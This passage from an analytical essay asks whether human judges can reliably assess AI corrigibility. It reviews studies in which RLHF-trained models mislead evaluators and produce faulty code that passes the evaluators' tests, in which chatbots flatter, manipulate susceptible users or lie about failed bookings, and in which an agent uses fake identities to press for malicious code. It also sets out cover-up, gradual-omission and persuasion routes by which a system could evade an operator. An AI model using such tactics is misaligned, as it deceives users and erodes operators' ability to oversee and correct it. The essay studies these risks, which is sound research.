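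The second change is the dangerous one when an operator judges whether an AI system is corrigible. A system that conceals its attempt to escape shutdown needs the operator to approve of something clearly wrong. An operator who wrongly rejects a harmless system loses its services but usually keeps control of it. Even the car-seller experiment, which involved an ordinary lie, showed a change only in whether people thought it worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger, and didn't show that they came to think the lie was fine.

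A search could produce larger effects than these. The experimenters chose a few wordings and orders by hand to test psychological theories, whereas a search could try thousands of presentations, keep the ones that work best and combine them. Suppose that each frame determines the verdict for 20% of people, independently of the other frames. Then at least one of three frames will determine the verdict for 1 − 0.8³, or about 49% of people, and at least one of five for about 67%. In ordinary life the frames would push in different directions, but an attacker could make them all push the same way.

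The calculation fails if the same 20% of people respond to every frame, because adding frames then changes nobody else's verdict. Demaree-Cotton considers both possibilities and says that research on moral judgment hasn't distinguished between them. She suspects that some people are more open to certain frames but nobody is immune to all of them. It is also unclear whether the effects of frames add up at all for someone who starts with a firm verdict.

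The experimenters had to keep the facts the same in both descriptions to show that a changed verdict was an error. An attacker would have a further advantage, because an AI system that reports on its own conduct can leave some facts out.

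## Systems optimized against human judges

A program can learn from people's past answers which inputs influence them, then search for inputs that influence them more. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such a program and tested it on volunteers. Companies run a related search, for other reasons, when they train language models to give answers that people approve of.

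### Steering people's choices

Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded people doing the ordinary version of a task, and trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this network towards a chosen result. The network stood in for people, as robust networks did for viewers in the image experiments, because training the adversary on people would have taken far too long. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

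| Task | What the adversary controlled | People behind the network | New people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two squares, hoping for a smiley face | When each square would pay out, with exactly 25 payouts assigned to each | 484 | 157 | People chose the adversary's preferred square 70% of the time, against 50% for no preference |
| Press a key for a common shape and hold back for a rare one, 350 times | When the rare shape appeared, always on 10% of trials | 770 | 139 | People made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
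| Invest money for ten rounds with a partner who decides how much to return | How much the partner returned | 232 | 209 with a greedy adversary, 155 with a fair one | The greedy adversary earned more than a random partner, and the fair one narrowed the gap in earnings |

In the task with two squares, the adversary assigned many of the unwanted square's payouts to turns when the person was unlikely to choose it, so the person rarely saw them. In the investment game, the greedy adversary repaid generously at first, then kept more for itself and returned nothing in the last round.

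People did not clearly make a mistake in either of these tasks. It is sensible to prefer the square that has paid out more often, or to trust a partner after several generous repayments. The adversary controlled people's evidence, and they drew reasonable conclusions from it. The effect was smallest in the key-pressing task, the only one with a clear rule to break, where errors rose from about 2.7% to 3.3% of trials. The extra errors were probably lapses of attention, since a blue triangle is easy to tell from an orange circle. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because in this task the adversary could only change the order of the shapes and couldn't see how the person was responding.

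These attacks depended on a good model of the target. The adversary trained for people steered the network to the preferred square 76.4% of the time, somewhat more often than it steered people there. It succeeded only 55.2% of the time against a simple learning algorithm called Q-learning, although an adversary trained for that algorithm succeeded 73.4% of the time.

*Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 analysis of such attacks on the two-square and key-pressing tasks, fitted networks with only four internal units, few enough to inspect. It found that the adversary changes the overall pattern of behaviour instead of winning one choice at a time, for example by reversing the direction in which the modelled person's preference settles when no rewards arrive. The analysis also proposes a way to audit reward schedules for such steering that wouldn't rely on the targeted person noticing they were being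 steered.

### Training on human approval

Many chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a language model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The reward model is another stand-in for people, and training adjusts the language model in search of answers that the reward model scores highly.

Developers optimize systems against human judges to get better answers. Let R\*(x) be 1 if answer x is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let H(x) be 1 if a human evaluator approves of x and 0 otherwise. R\* is usually impractical to measure, so training increases a prediction of H instead. If training raises H without raising R\*, it produces more incorrect answers that evaluators approve of (H = 1 and R\* = 0). These are adversarial examples for people in Goodfellow's broad sense.

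If a reward model favours an answer that people reject, developers can correct the error by collecting new ratings and training the next version on them. Collecting more ratings doesn't help when the answer fools the raters themselves, because the new ratings repeat the error.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured this effect on human evaluators. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, which they could check by running their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and were not told whether an answer came from a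 model before or after RLHF.

| Task | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after RLHF | All evaluations that were mistaken, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model made for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but barely more of the answers were correct. Each question had only two options, so an evaluator guessing at random would have been wrong half the time. If the training had only made the arguments harder to follow, the error rate should have risen towards 50% and stopped there. The actual error rate of 58.5% suggests that the arguments led evaluators towards the wrong answer.

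The reference verdicts are better here than in most of the image experiments. Groups of three to five readers with no time limit determined the correct answers about the passages, and an average of 34 tests determined whether a program worked. The evaluators' errors were therefore real mistakes, but mistakes of fact. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Someone with three minutes has to rely on the model's argument, and invented statistics or a well-chosen quotation can mislead even a reader who knows what a correct answer is.

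### Faults in the training setup

Wen and colleagues presented their result as an unintended product of ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique presented in 2026 by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, disputes this. They examined the code for the question task and found that the reward model never received the passage, so it could score answers only on how plausible they sounded. The language model received only about the first 482 tokens of each passage. They estimate that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. In the programming task, the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

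Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three setups, the one that used the questions and the general reward model. They restored the full passages, used a newer language model and had it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn correct answers, but doesn't by itself explain why accuracy fell in the original setup while the reward model's score rose.

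The original team stands by its claim in a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. The team says that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check long documents. This defends the setup as a model of poor supervision, but does less to show that competent developers would get the same result. The original paper also didn't mention the shortened inputs or the hidden passage.

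The critique leaves the human result largely intact, since Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and people did approve more wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues had trained. The faults may even make the experiment more informative about whether a search can find wrong answers that people accept, because a reward model that can't check the truth rewards plausibility alone. How often normal training has the same effect remains uncertain. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on actual correctness misled evaluators far less often, which also suggests that the damage depends on how far the reward departs from the truth.

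### Flattery and susceptible users

Companies can also train a model on feedback from its ordinary users, such as thumbs-up ratings. Users usually aren't checking whether an answer is correct, and may reward it for agreeing with them. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users, which were themselves language models. The chatbot's developers had already trained it to behave safely. Within a few rounds of the new training, it learned to encourage harmful habits, agree with extreme political opinions, and claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. The simulated users rewarded this lie because they couldn't see the failed booking.

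In one experiment, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations respond positively to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An auditor who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing no susceptible users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the change. Adding safety examples to the training improved the chatbot's test scores but did little to stop the behaviour. Removing conversations that another model had flagged worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

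These experiments show what training can do when some users are easy to exploit, but not how many real users are easy to exploit. The simulation also made the susceptible users easy to find, because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. A model in real use would have to infer this from the current conversation or its memory of earlier ones. Both this study and that of Wen and colleagues used small language models released in 2023 or 2024, so neither measures what current systems can do.

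In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy in check. Trials with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

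OpenAI had made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from user ratings. The case does show that people can like a system's individual answers but object to the system once they see the pattern. Some people noticed the problem before release, but OpenAI gave more weight to the approval it had measured.

### Persuasion and misapplied concepts

By 2026, AI systems could persuade people more effectively than human experts could, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI changed people's attitudes more than elite competitive debaters did. It also compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points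 more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, 14.7 percentage points more than talking to canvassers did (interval 11.3 to 18.1). The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage, since their work usually involves speaking to people. The stakes were also small. Still, the result shows that AI's advantage extends beyond people's stated opinions to how they use their own money.

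The experiments measure how strongly AI can influence people, but they don't establish whether it makes their judgment better or worse. The donation study drew on concrete facts about what a donation achieves, and someone who hears such facts for the first time may have good reason to give more. Changing one's attitude on a disputed political question, or one's verdict on a trolley dilemma, is also not in itself an error.

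People misapply a concept when they know the relevant facts and still classify a case wrongly. This is different from being misinformed or changing one's mind on a disputed question. The evaluators who approved faulty programs thought the programs worked. They would have misapplied the concept of a working program only if they had seen one fail a required test and still called it correct. An operator who calls an AI system corrigible without knowing that it copied itself to escape shutdown is only misinformed, but one who knows this and still calls it corrigible has misapplied the concept. None of these experiments made people misapply a concept in this sense.

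The persuasion results apply only partly to corrigibility, and more to some parts of the concept than to others. To mislead an operator about whether a system stopped on command, a persuasive speaker has to hide or misstate a fact. Judgments of manipulation are easier to sway because they are often disputed, like the questions on which AI out-persuaded the debaters. A system that can shift opinions about public policy might also shift an operator's opinion about whether its conduct was acceptable.

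Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, came closer to testing judgments that have a right answer. They showed more than 200 people an AI system's answers to questions in fields such as medicine, business, law and mathematics. Correct answers came with honest explanations, and wrong answers came with explanations designed to make them convincing. Fan and colleagues varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout of the explanations and asked people how much they trusted the answers. People trusted the wrong answers almost as much as the correct ones.

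The difference in trust between the two kinds of answer doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, because both the answer and its explanation changed. People who don't know the subject might have trusted a wrong answer nearly as much with a plain explanation. Other results suggest that wording did matter, since trust held up best when the explanation read like an expert's and fell sharply when the style didn't suit the subject. People were most vulnerable on harder questions and in fields that depend on facts, such as medicine, and less so in mathematics and law, where they could follow the logic themselves. Younger people, people with less formal education, and people who already trusted AI were also more vulnerable.

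### Whether careful reasoning protects people

Many of these failures involved people who were hurried or couldn't easily check what they were told. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's reply to Dai's claim that human values may fail the way classifiers do gives a reason to expect people to do better in other conditions. Shah agrees that people's quick intuitions about values would often be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. But he argues that people can also reason explicitly and recognise the limits of what they know, so they should often be able to notice that a case is suspicious. An image classifier that labels a bear "truck" has no such second process for checking the label.

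Dai replied that explicit reasoning probably has adversarial examples too, namely arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. He accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, since people often feel confused when the two disagree. This check fails when one is confident enough to override the other, or when both are wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards a conclusion they already want. He thought the check might protect people from each other much of the time, though he counted Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as failures. He doubted that it would withstand a much stronger search for adversarial examples. Even a person who notices the confusion may not know what the safe choice is.

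Shah largely agreed that such arguments may exist, but pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked in environments very unlike the one in which people evolved, whereas machine adversarial examples lie very close to images on which the classifier does well. Shah and Dai disagreed more about how long people would take to reach correct judgments than about whether they eventually would. Dai allowed that reasoning might get people there, given enough time and discussion with friendly people, but thought that this might be true of only a small fraction of people. An operator who has to decide today whether to shut a system down doesn't have that time.

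Little research tests the dispute directly. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 articles on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with people. The available evidence concerns four kinds of protection.

More time helps people judge accurately when they can use it to check the evidence. In their review of earlier research, Fan and colleagues report that people with longer to decide check an AI system's suggestions more and reach more accurate decisions, while people under tight deadlines tend to follow the AI. In Wen and colleagues' question task, untimed readers determined the correct answers, so careful reading could settle those questions. But evaluators in the programming task spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, 558 seconds compared with 540, and still made more errors. An 18-second difference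 is too small to show what an extra hour would have done. In the study of professional philosophers, extra thought didn't reduce the effects of wording and order, but those participants already had all the facts.

Tools protect people only if they test something the system hasn't already been optimized to satisfy. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. After this training, the model's faulty programs could pass all the evaluators' tests, even though the model had never seen them. Before RLHF, faulty programs typically failed the first test. In one example, an evaluator accepted a program that passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while a program from the earlier model that passed 58.3% often failed the evaluator's first test.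 Both programs still failed the full benchmark, because it tested much more than the training had rewarded.

An automatic detector that examined a model's internal activity for signs of deceptive output also performed poorly on the models trained with RLHF, doing little better than guessing. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

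Warnings may make people more suspicious without helping them tell good answers from bad ones. In Fan and colleagues' study, people who repeatedly detected misleading explanations gradually lost trust, but a run of honest ones restored it. Their trust in each answer depended mainly on the explanation given with it, and little on earlier ones. In the study of moral advice, people were influenced even when they knew the adviser was a chatbot.

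The 2025 review argues that attacks can reduce their own effectiveness, because people stop relying on an AI system after they catch a few obvious errors. An attacker could avoid this by behaving well until people stop checking. In simulations by Fan and colleagues, a few well-timed attacks did more damage than frequent ones. However, the simulated users followed an assumed rule for gaining and losing trust, so the result needs testing on people.

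**Panels of judges** help only if the judges make different errors. In the question task with its own reward model, an evaluator approved a wrong answer 65.1% of the time after RLHF. If three evaluators with that error rate judged independently and the majority decided, the panel would approve

0.651³ + 3 × 0.651² × 0.349 ≈ 72%

of the wrong answers, which is worse than a single evaluator. Requiring all three to approve would reduce this to 0.651³, or about 28%. The same rule would have let through about 7% before RLHF, when a single evaluator approved 41.0%. A panel that must be unanimous would also reject more correct answers.

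The 28% is probably too low, because some wrong answers are more convincing than others and would tend to fool all three judges. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training raised the error rates of 71 to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward model, so the effect wasn't limited to a few gullible people. When Dai wondered whether different systems that check each other might resist adversarial examples, Shah answered that combining several neural networks mostly doesn't help, because adversarial examples transfer between them. A panel would do better if its members had different information, for example if one read the system's report and another inspected the server.

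One reported case favours Shah's view. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported in 2026 that the maintainer of an open-source project had rejected malicious code, although an AI agent had used fake identities to press for its acceptance. A maintainer can read and run proposed code, so they can deliberate using evidence other than its supporters' claims. But we can't infer from one refusal how often such pressure succeeds. If a maintainer had accepted the code and never discovered what it did, the case might not have been reported.

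## Whether corrigible and incorrigible conduct form two separate groups

Training on human approval can produce answers that people approve only because they can't see what is wrong with them. In 2022, Paul Christiano used such failures to argue that corrigible and incorrigible conduct are clearly different. He was replying to *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, a post from that year in which Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged readers to write a better list of corrigibility principles than his own. Yudkowsky wanted principles, such as having little impact on anything outside the task, that engineers might build into an AI system so that it could carry out a limited task without destroying the world. Christiano doubted that a long list of features such as "shuts down when asked" would help anyone build or understand such a system. He looked instead for a reason why the two kinds of conduct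 might be distinct.

### The broken vase

In Christiano's main example, someone asks an assistant to clean a house, and the assistant accidentally breaks a valuable vase. He lists four things the assistant might do next. He gives similar lists for a system whose operator has asked it to turn off, and for one whose operator is inspecting its thinking with interpretability tools, which show what goes on inside a network.

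| | Broken vase | Request to turn off | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tell the owner | Turn off promptly and shut off other systems too | Ignore the tools |
| 2 | Clear up the pieces and say nothing | Turn off without cleaning up | Try to think in ways that will look good |
| 3 | Hide the evidence badly and deny knowing about the vase | Stay on, and try but fail to prevent a low rating | Try to hide the evidence of those thoughts, and fail |
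| 4 | Replace the vase with a similar one and lie elaborately | Stay on and overpower the operator, who can no longer give a low rating | Hide all evidence of deception |

The owner prefers being told about the vase to silence, and silence to a clumsy cover-up. An owner who knew everything would rate the perfect cover-up lowest, but this owner sees a clean house with a vase in its usual place and gives the perfect cover-up the highest rating of the four. The ratings therefore fall across the first three options and rise at the fourth.

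Christiano thinks this pattern is general. A system that slightly reduces what its operator knows or controls gets a lower rating, because the operator notices. If the system goes so far that the operator no longer knows what happened or can no longer respond, its rating goes up. Highly rated conduct therefore falls into two separate groups, one around the honest report and one around the perfect cover-up. He calls the first group corrigible and the second incorrigible.

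The claim covers only conduct that the operator rates well. Clumsy cover-ups happen, and they fall between an honest report and a perfect deception, but the claim excludes them because operators rate them badly.

Christiano told a reader that a distinction is crisp, rather than just well defined, if the space has two disconnected parts, so that it doesn't matter exactly where anyone draws the line. "Taller than 180 centimetres" is well defined but not crisp, because some people are 179.9 centimetres tall and others 180.1. "On the island of Ireland or on the island of Great Britain" is crisp for towns, because moving the line within the sea between the islands doesn't change which island a town is on. The everyday categories in the furniture experiments had no such gap.

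Christiano accepts that the owner may not want to hear about every breakage. Whether the assistant should mention a cheap cup depends on how the owner values their time. He thinks such details don't affect which conduct falls into which group, since the elaborate lie is clearly separate from corrigible conduct either way.

### What the argument needs from human judges

In the fourth vase option, the owner approves of conduct they would condemn if they knew about it. If someone searched for conduct that the owner rates highly, this option would be an adversarial example in Goodfellow's broad sense. Christiano's argument depends on human judges getting this option wrong, because otherwise there would be only one group of well-rated conduct. He therefore doesn't assume that human judges are adversarially robust.

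The owner misjudges the system's conduct because they lack information. Seeing the receipt for the replacement vase would probably change their mind at once, because they already understand what it means to hide a breakage. In the shutdown example, an operator whom the system has overpowered may know exactly what it did and still be unable to give it a low rating. Neither person misapplies the concept of corrigibility.

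Christiano splits corrigibility into two parts. The first is a rough sense of what it means to be informed and in control. He doesn't expect this sense to be crisp, but he thinks an ordinary human version of it may be enough, even for overseeing systems far more capable than people. The second part, which provides the crispness, is how people respond when they lose a little control. They notice and try to regain it, so small losses of control lead to bad ratings.

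This still requires operators to notice small losses of information or control and to care about them. The argument also relies on their fully informed view as the standard, because Christiano ranks the perfect cover-up as worst based on what the owner would think if they understood it.

Critics of plans to train AI systems to be corrigible have objected that nobody yet understands corrigibility. They argue that people who label examples will go by what looks corrigible to them and will make systematic errors that a capable system can exploit. The objection is weak in the case of the vase, because an owner can know they would want to be told about it without having a theory of corrigibility. It is stronger where people disagree about what counts as remaining in control.

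How far the ratings dip depends on how often the operator notices. Suppose, for illustration, that the owner gives 1 out of 10 to any cover-up they discover and 10 when nothing seems wrong. If they discover a weak cover-up with probability q, its average rating is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 10 = 10 − 9q.

An observant owner with q = 8/9 gives it 2 on average, and a distracted owner with q = 0.2 gives it 8.2. If an honest report earns 9, the dip is seven points for the observant owner and less than one for the distracted owner, even though the assistant behaves the same way in both houses. The size of the dip therefore depends on the judge as well as the conduct. It shrinks when the system gets better at concealment or the operator has less time to check.

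An operator who corrects every visible failure also loses the evidence they provide. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) makes this kind of objection to Christiano's broader hope that people can gradually correct a nearly corrigible system until it is fully corrigible. According to the post, testing and correction soon remove the problems people can detect, but stop helping before they reach the most important ones.

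As an invented example, suppose an agency tries out 100 assistants, of whom 60 report breakages, 25 hide them badly and 15 hide them perfectly. The agency dismisses the 25 it catches. Every remaining assistant has a clean record, but the share who hide breakages perfectly has risen from 15% to 20%. Someone who has dealt only with these 75 might conclude that honest assistants are easy to recognise.

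### One dimension and many

Each of Christiano's lists changes conduct in one direction, towards more effective concealment or resistance. Another reader agreed that the two groups looked separate along that line, but doubted that they would stay separate in three dimensions, or in however many are needed to describe real plans. Extra dimensions could allow a route between the groups, just as a walker can leave a path to get around a pond. The reader suggested that such a route might open if the system became able to argue about philosophy, became uncertain about what its operator wants, or learned to distract parts of its own mind without the other parts noticing.

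Corrigible and incorrigible conduct form two separate groups only if every series of small changes from honest reporting to incorrigible conduct includes a step that the operator rates as less than good. The vase example shows that one such series does. To connect the groups, a critic needs to find only one series in which the operator rates every step as good.

If 50 routes each had an independent 90% chance of containing a dip, the chance that all 50 contained one would be only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But the dips may have a common cause. In a related debate about corrigibility, one participant pointed out that we can be sure 1 + 1 doesn't equal 3, 4 or any later number, however long the list, because one argument covers every case. Christiano's argument is similar, since any route on which operators notice a loss of control and mind it will have a dip. That leaves a worry about routes on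 which operators don't notice the loss or don't mind it.

Christiano grants that nobody can write down a space of behaviours in which the two groups are disconnected. If someone could, he says, the problem would probably be solved. One difficulty is deciding which kinds of conduct are close together. If distance is measured by the number of words changed, corrigible and incorrigible reports can be neighbours. For example, "the vase is broken" and "the vase is not broken" differ by one word, even though one is honest and the other is a lie.

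He falls back on a difference in kind. The operator gives corrigible conduct a good rating because he understands it and approves, but gives incorrigible conduct one because he doesn't understand it or can't respond. This distinction doesn't depend on distances, and it still holds for the distracted owner, who rates the weak cover-up almost as highly as the honest report, but out of ignorance.

Christiano says that anyone who wants to show that corrigibility is unworkable should attack this distinction, and that pointing to the many ways a system could interfere with its operator makes no progress. He is right that a long list of bad methods doesn't make the distinction unclear. There are countless ways to forge a banknote, but the difference between real and forged notes is still clear. A better objection would describe conduct that gets its rating partly from the operator's understanding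 and partly from interference with that understanding.

### Routes without a barrier

In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, restated the argument as a landscape with two basins, one corrigible and one incorrigible, and a barrier between them. In the vase example, the barrier is the low rating for a bad cover-up. He read Yudkowsky's principles as ways to make the corrigible basin harder to leave, or the incorrigible one harder to reach or less deadly. A rule that limits a system's impact may help because elaborate deception often requires complicated changes to the environment, although he doesn't think this protection is reliable.

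Kulveit is mainly concerned that narrow tunnels with little or no barrier may connect the basins. He thinks the worst case is hard because of these tunnels, since otherwise there would be many ways to make the separation hold in most directions. Operators who meet only ordinary conduct might never come across a tunnel, but a system searching for conduct its operator approves of could still find one.

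One kind of tunnel consists of changes too small for the operator to notice. Suppose an assistant cuts 5% of the remaining detail from its report each month, and the operator never notices a change that small. After two years, the report contains 0.95^24, or about 29%, of the original detail. The operator would have objected to losing the other 71% at once. An independent record or an old report would reveal the loss.

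Other tunnels involve what the operator wants, and a better record helps less with those. The ratings in the following example are invented, and a rating of at least 8 counts as good. The owner gives each rating at the time, based only on what they know then.

| Step | Concealment | Rating | Persuasion | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant reports the broken vase | 9 | The owner wants to hear about every breakage, and does | 9 |
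| 2 | It clears up silently | 6 | The assistant persuades the owner to ask only about breakages worth over £50 | 9 |
| 3 | It hides the breakage badly | 2 | It persuades the owner to raise the limit to £1,000 | 9 |
| 4 | It hides the breakage perfectly | 10 | It persuades the owner to stop asking for reports | 9 |

Ratings on the concealment route drop to 2, so there is a gap between its two ends if only good ratings count. The persuasion route has no such gap, because every step on it passes the threshold. At the end of either route, an assistant can break a valuable vase without the owner hearing about it. But on the persuasion route, the owner knows they receive no reports and sincerely says they don't want any.

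Whether the persuasion route leads from corrigible to incorrigible conduct depends on how the assistant persuaded the owner. If it truthfully pointed out that the owner spent two hours a week reading about chipped cups, and the owner weighed this against the value of the reports, then every step is corrigible, including the last. But if it made the reports tedious on purpose, raised the subject whenever the owner was tired, and treated every request for detail as an insult, most people would call that manipulation. The same four steps would then have led to incorrigible conduct without a single bad rating, so the ratings alone can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

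Christiano's difference in kind doesn't settle the matter either. The owner understands and approves of the final arrangement, which fits Christiano's description of the corrigible group. But the approval may result from interference, which would put the conduct in the incorrigible group. Telling the owner about the tedious reports might restore their old wishes. But if the persuasion has changed what the owner cares about, they may hear the whole story and still not want reports.

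The owner's original wishes also cannot decide the question by themselves. The owner at step 1 might have rejected the arrangement at step 4, but people sometimes have good reasons for accepting what they first rejected. If every change that the earlier owner would have refused counted as manipulation, an honest assistant could never advise the owner to read fewer reports. Accounts of manipulation differ on what separates it from legitimate persuasion.

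The example shows that the dip on the concealment route doesn't guarantee one on the persuasion route, because the owner no longer minds the loss, and Christiano's argument depends on them noticing and resisting it. The example doesn't show that a route without a dip exists in practice. A real owner might grow suspicious at step 3, or a friend might ask why nobody has mentioned the missing vase. Either would produce a dip, and Christiano's argument would apply again.

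### Checkable events and contested judgments

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) expect a corrigible system, among other things, to accept shutdown, be actively transparent, and not deceive or manipulate people. Of these traits, accepting shutdown depends least on human judgment, because whether a system stopped and whether a copy kept running elsewhere are matters of fact.

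Hidden facts are nearly as easy to check for, since an inspector can compare a log with an independent record. Christiano puts honesty near the core of corrigibility and sees lying about sensor tampering as the central way for a system to fail. His argument is strongest here, because almost anyone would rate a lie badly if they knew about it. Somebody still has to judge which omissions matter, since no report can include everything. For example, an owner who doesn't care about chipped cups hasn't been deceived when nobody mentions one.

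Identifying manipulation depends most on judgment, because no record can establish whether it was fair to raise the subject when the owner was tired. The operator's sense of being in control is unreliable too, because someone who has happily given up their reports may feel as much in control as before.

Manipulation can also weaken the parts of corrigibility that can be checked. A system may persuade its operator that it needn't stop its background tasks at shutdown, or that certain logs aren't worth keeping. What the system did is still a matter of fact, but the operator now judges it by a different standard or has no record of it. If the operator wrote the rules down beforehand, the operator or someone else could compare the system's later conduct with them. They could then see that the standard had changed, but they would still have to judge whether the operator had good reason to change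 it.

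## Where informing an operator ends and manipulation begins

An assistant that persuades its owner to stop asking for reports is still corrigible if it did so by giving good advice, but not if it wore the owner down. As the alignment researcher Max Harms points out, the 2015 paper *Corrigibility* requires that an AI system not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. People can therefore judge corrigibility only as reliably as they can judge manipulation.

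### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) starts with a hypothetical example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans and has failed to convince her with reasons. He could exaggerate the advantages of his own plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her judgment, or threaten to sulk. People commonly call all of these manipulation, and philosophers have proposed three main accounts of what makes them manipulative.

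**Bypassing reason.** On this account, manipulation gets around a person's capacity to deliberate. Taken literally, the account covers only influences like hypnosis and subliminal messages. It excludes all of Irving's tactics, because Tonya still thinks about what to do. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum propose a looser version, in which manipulation is influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A teenager who manipulates a parent by nagging for a new phone is a counterexample, because the parent knows exactly what the teenager is doing and why.

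A manipulator who uses trickery leads someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, unwarranted guilt, or too much attention to something unimportant. Iago manipulates Othello this way. But Irving can manipulate Tonya without causing any false belief if he truthfully tells her that he will end their friendship unless she gives in.

**Pressure.** A manipulator may also make refusal unpleasant, though not enough to count as coercion, as when a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if the patient doesn't take a drug. But Iago manipulates Othello without pressure, by leaving a handkerchief where Othello will draw the wrong conclusion from it. Most philosophers who discuss pressure accept that manipulation doesn't require it, and say only that it is one form of manipulation.

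Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Robert Noggle suggests that both work by causing mistakes, because a person who gives in to pressure acts against their own better judgment. Shlomo Cohen argues that no definition will work. He thinks influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features of manipulation it has, such as exploiting a weakness or hiding how it works, and that there is no clear boundary between manipulation and other influence.

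If Cohen is right, manipulation isn't crisp in Christiano's sense. The concept may still be useful, since people correctly classify chairs as furniture even though they disagree about bookends. But an AI system can choose how it influences the operator, so it could look for influence that is strong enough to change the operator's mind but mild enough that people would dispute whether it was manipulation.

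Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. If a program tries many kinds of notification and keeps the ones that increase sales, it may end up using guilt trips that nobody planned. Accounts that require intent would not count this as manipulation. Michael Klenk's account would, because it requires only that the influencer disregard whether a method shows people real reasons to act. Training on human approval raises the same question, since it can select for misleading answers that nobody intended.

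### Five ways of telling the truth

The accounts diverge most when an AI system says nothing false. Suppose a system runs a warehouse, and its operator is considering shutting it down for a week so that engineers can inspect it. The system says only true things in each of these invented cases:

1. The operator asks how many orders a shutdown would delay, and the system answers 300.
2. The operator hasn't asked. The system mentions the delay, and also the faults that an inspection might find.
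3. The system says openly that it advises against the shutdown, and gives its reasons along with the best argument on the other side.
4. The system describes one typical customer whose order would be late, because this operator follows stories better than figures and it wants the operator to understand the cost.
5. The system predicts how the operator would react to each relevant fact, and mentions only the facts that make a shutdown least likely.

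Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company treats as the final authority on how its AI model Claude should behave, offers another way to judge these cases. It defines manipulation as influencing people through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency, which is close to the first philosophical account. It defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't agreed to and "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". This disclosure test can be extended from false beliefs to influence in general by considering whether the operator would object on learning how and why the system chose its words.

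| Case | Bypasses reason? | Trickery? | Pressure? | Disclosure test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers a question | No | No | No | Passes |
| 2. Volunteers both sides | No | No | No | Passes |
| 3. Argues openly | No | No, if it believes its arguments | No | Passes, since its aim is already known |
| 4. Picks a story to aid understanding | Disputed, since stories work partly through feeling | No, if the customer is typical | No | Probably passes |
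| 5. Picks facts for their effect on the decision | Yes, if hidden influence counts | Yes, if the selection leaves a false impression | No | Fails with most operators |

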